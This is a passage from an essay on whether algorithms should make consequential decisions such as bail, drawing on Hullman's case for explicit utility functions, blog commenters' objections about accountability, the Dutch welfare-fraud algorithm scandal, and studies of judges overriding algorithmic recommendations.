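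To the complaint that nobody can agree on a utility function, Hullman replies that one can try several and see what changes. Here are the results for three defendants:

| How bad a missed court date is, compared with jailing someone who would have appeared | 5% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Release | Release | Jail |
| 3 times as bad | Release | Jail | Jail |
| 9 times as bad | Release | Jail | Jail |

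People who disagree about the ratio can still agree about the first and third defendants, so they only need to argue about the second. But this doesn't settle the second case, and it works only if the utility functions include what people care about. If the dispute is about the defendant's children, for example, the comparison doesn't help, because none of the three rows includes them.

In the discussion under Hullman's essay, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests that people can also use decision analysis in reverse. If they don't want to choose the option that scores best, they can look for the assumption that is wrong. He thinks the method is most useful to institutions, which have to justify their decisions to others. Another commenter had helped to schedule salmon fishing in British Columbia for commercial fleets, First Nations and sport fishers. Someone at a meeting said the scheduling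 model was worthless because nobody could measure the salmon population accurately. The commenter agreed about the measurements, but said that managing the fishery without a model would have required even more guesses.

Making the objective explicit is politically difficult, which may explain why institutions avoid it. One commenter on a post by Lizzie, an ecologist who writes on the same blog, said that defining a utility function often starts an intractable argument about priorities. Simpler statistical methods had let the commenter build their own choices into the analysis "without anyone noticing". Hullman's argument is strongest against this sort of concealment and weaker against Wang and colleagues, who specify what they think such systems should achieve and argue that most fail to achieve it.

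### Who answers for the decision?

A commenter called Dale accepted nearly all of Hullman's defence but still objected to letting a computer decide. Dale's example is a policy on how much to help families pay for health insurance. Analysts could agree on a utility function and find the best option, but some families would lose under any option. Dale thinks a person should make that choice, feel its effect on those families and answer to them for it. Evidence that the computer chooses better can't refute this objection.

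Hullman replied that bringing this kind of care into decisions may conflict with reducing harm across a whole population. She also agreed with another commenter that bureaucracies made decisions by impersonal rules long before AI. Dale accepted that but didn't find it reassuring, since it meant people had already lost some of their sense of responsibility.

An institution could try to include accountability in the calculation. Suppose that a rule acting alone would lead to 100 missed court dates a year, and that letting judges overrule it would lead to 120, with the same number of people in jail. Having a judge answer for each decision would then mean 20 more missed dates a year. This makes the choice clearer, but somebody must still decide whether accountability is worth the extra missed dates, and using the rule to decide whether judges should be able to overrule it would assume the answer.

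Dale doesn't object to computers that only advise, and compares them to calculators. Dale also lets a thermostat control the heating at home. When somebody in the family is cold, they know who set it and can ask for a change. This suggests that accountability doesn't require a person to make each decision, provided that the people affected can find whoever chose the rule and get it corrected.

Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the accusations were based on incorrect data, which the parents had no effective way to challenge. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the scandal, but far too late to help those families. A proper appeals system would have needed staff and time, which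 would have used up some of the savings that make automation attractive.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't ensure that they decide independently. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some bail cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 50 per cent more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the algorithm if the defendant then committed a violent crime. If so, the advice changed decisions partly by making judges less accountable for them, which is the opposite of what Dale wants from a human decision-maker.

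In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events.

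A court could follow Meehl's advice by recording every override and checking later which judges were right. Collecting enough cases for each judge would take years, and the court still wouldn't know what the people they jailed would have done if released. If the court then allowed only the successful judges to overrule the algorithm, it would make fewer mistakes, but most defendants would appear before a judge who had no power to change the result. Dale would presumably object, because the defendant could no longer hold the judge in the room responsible.
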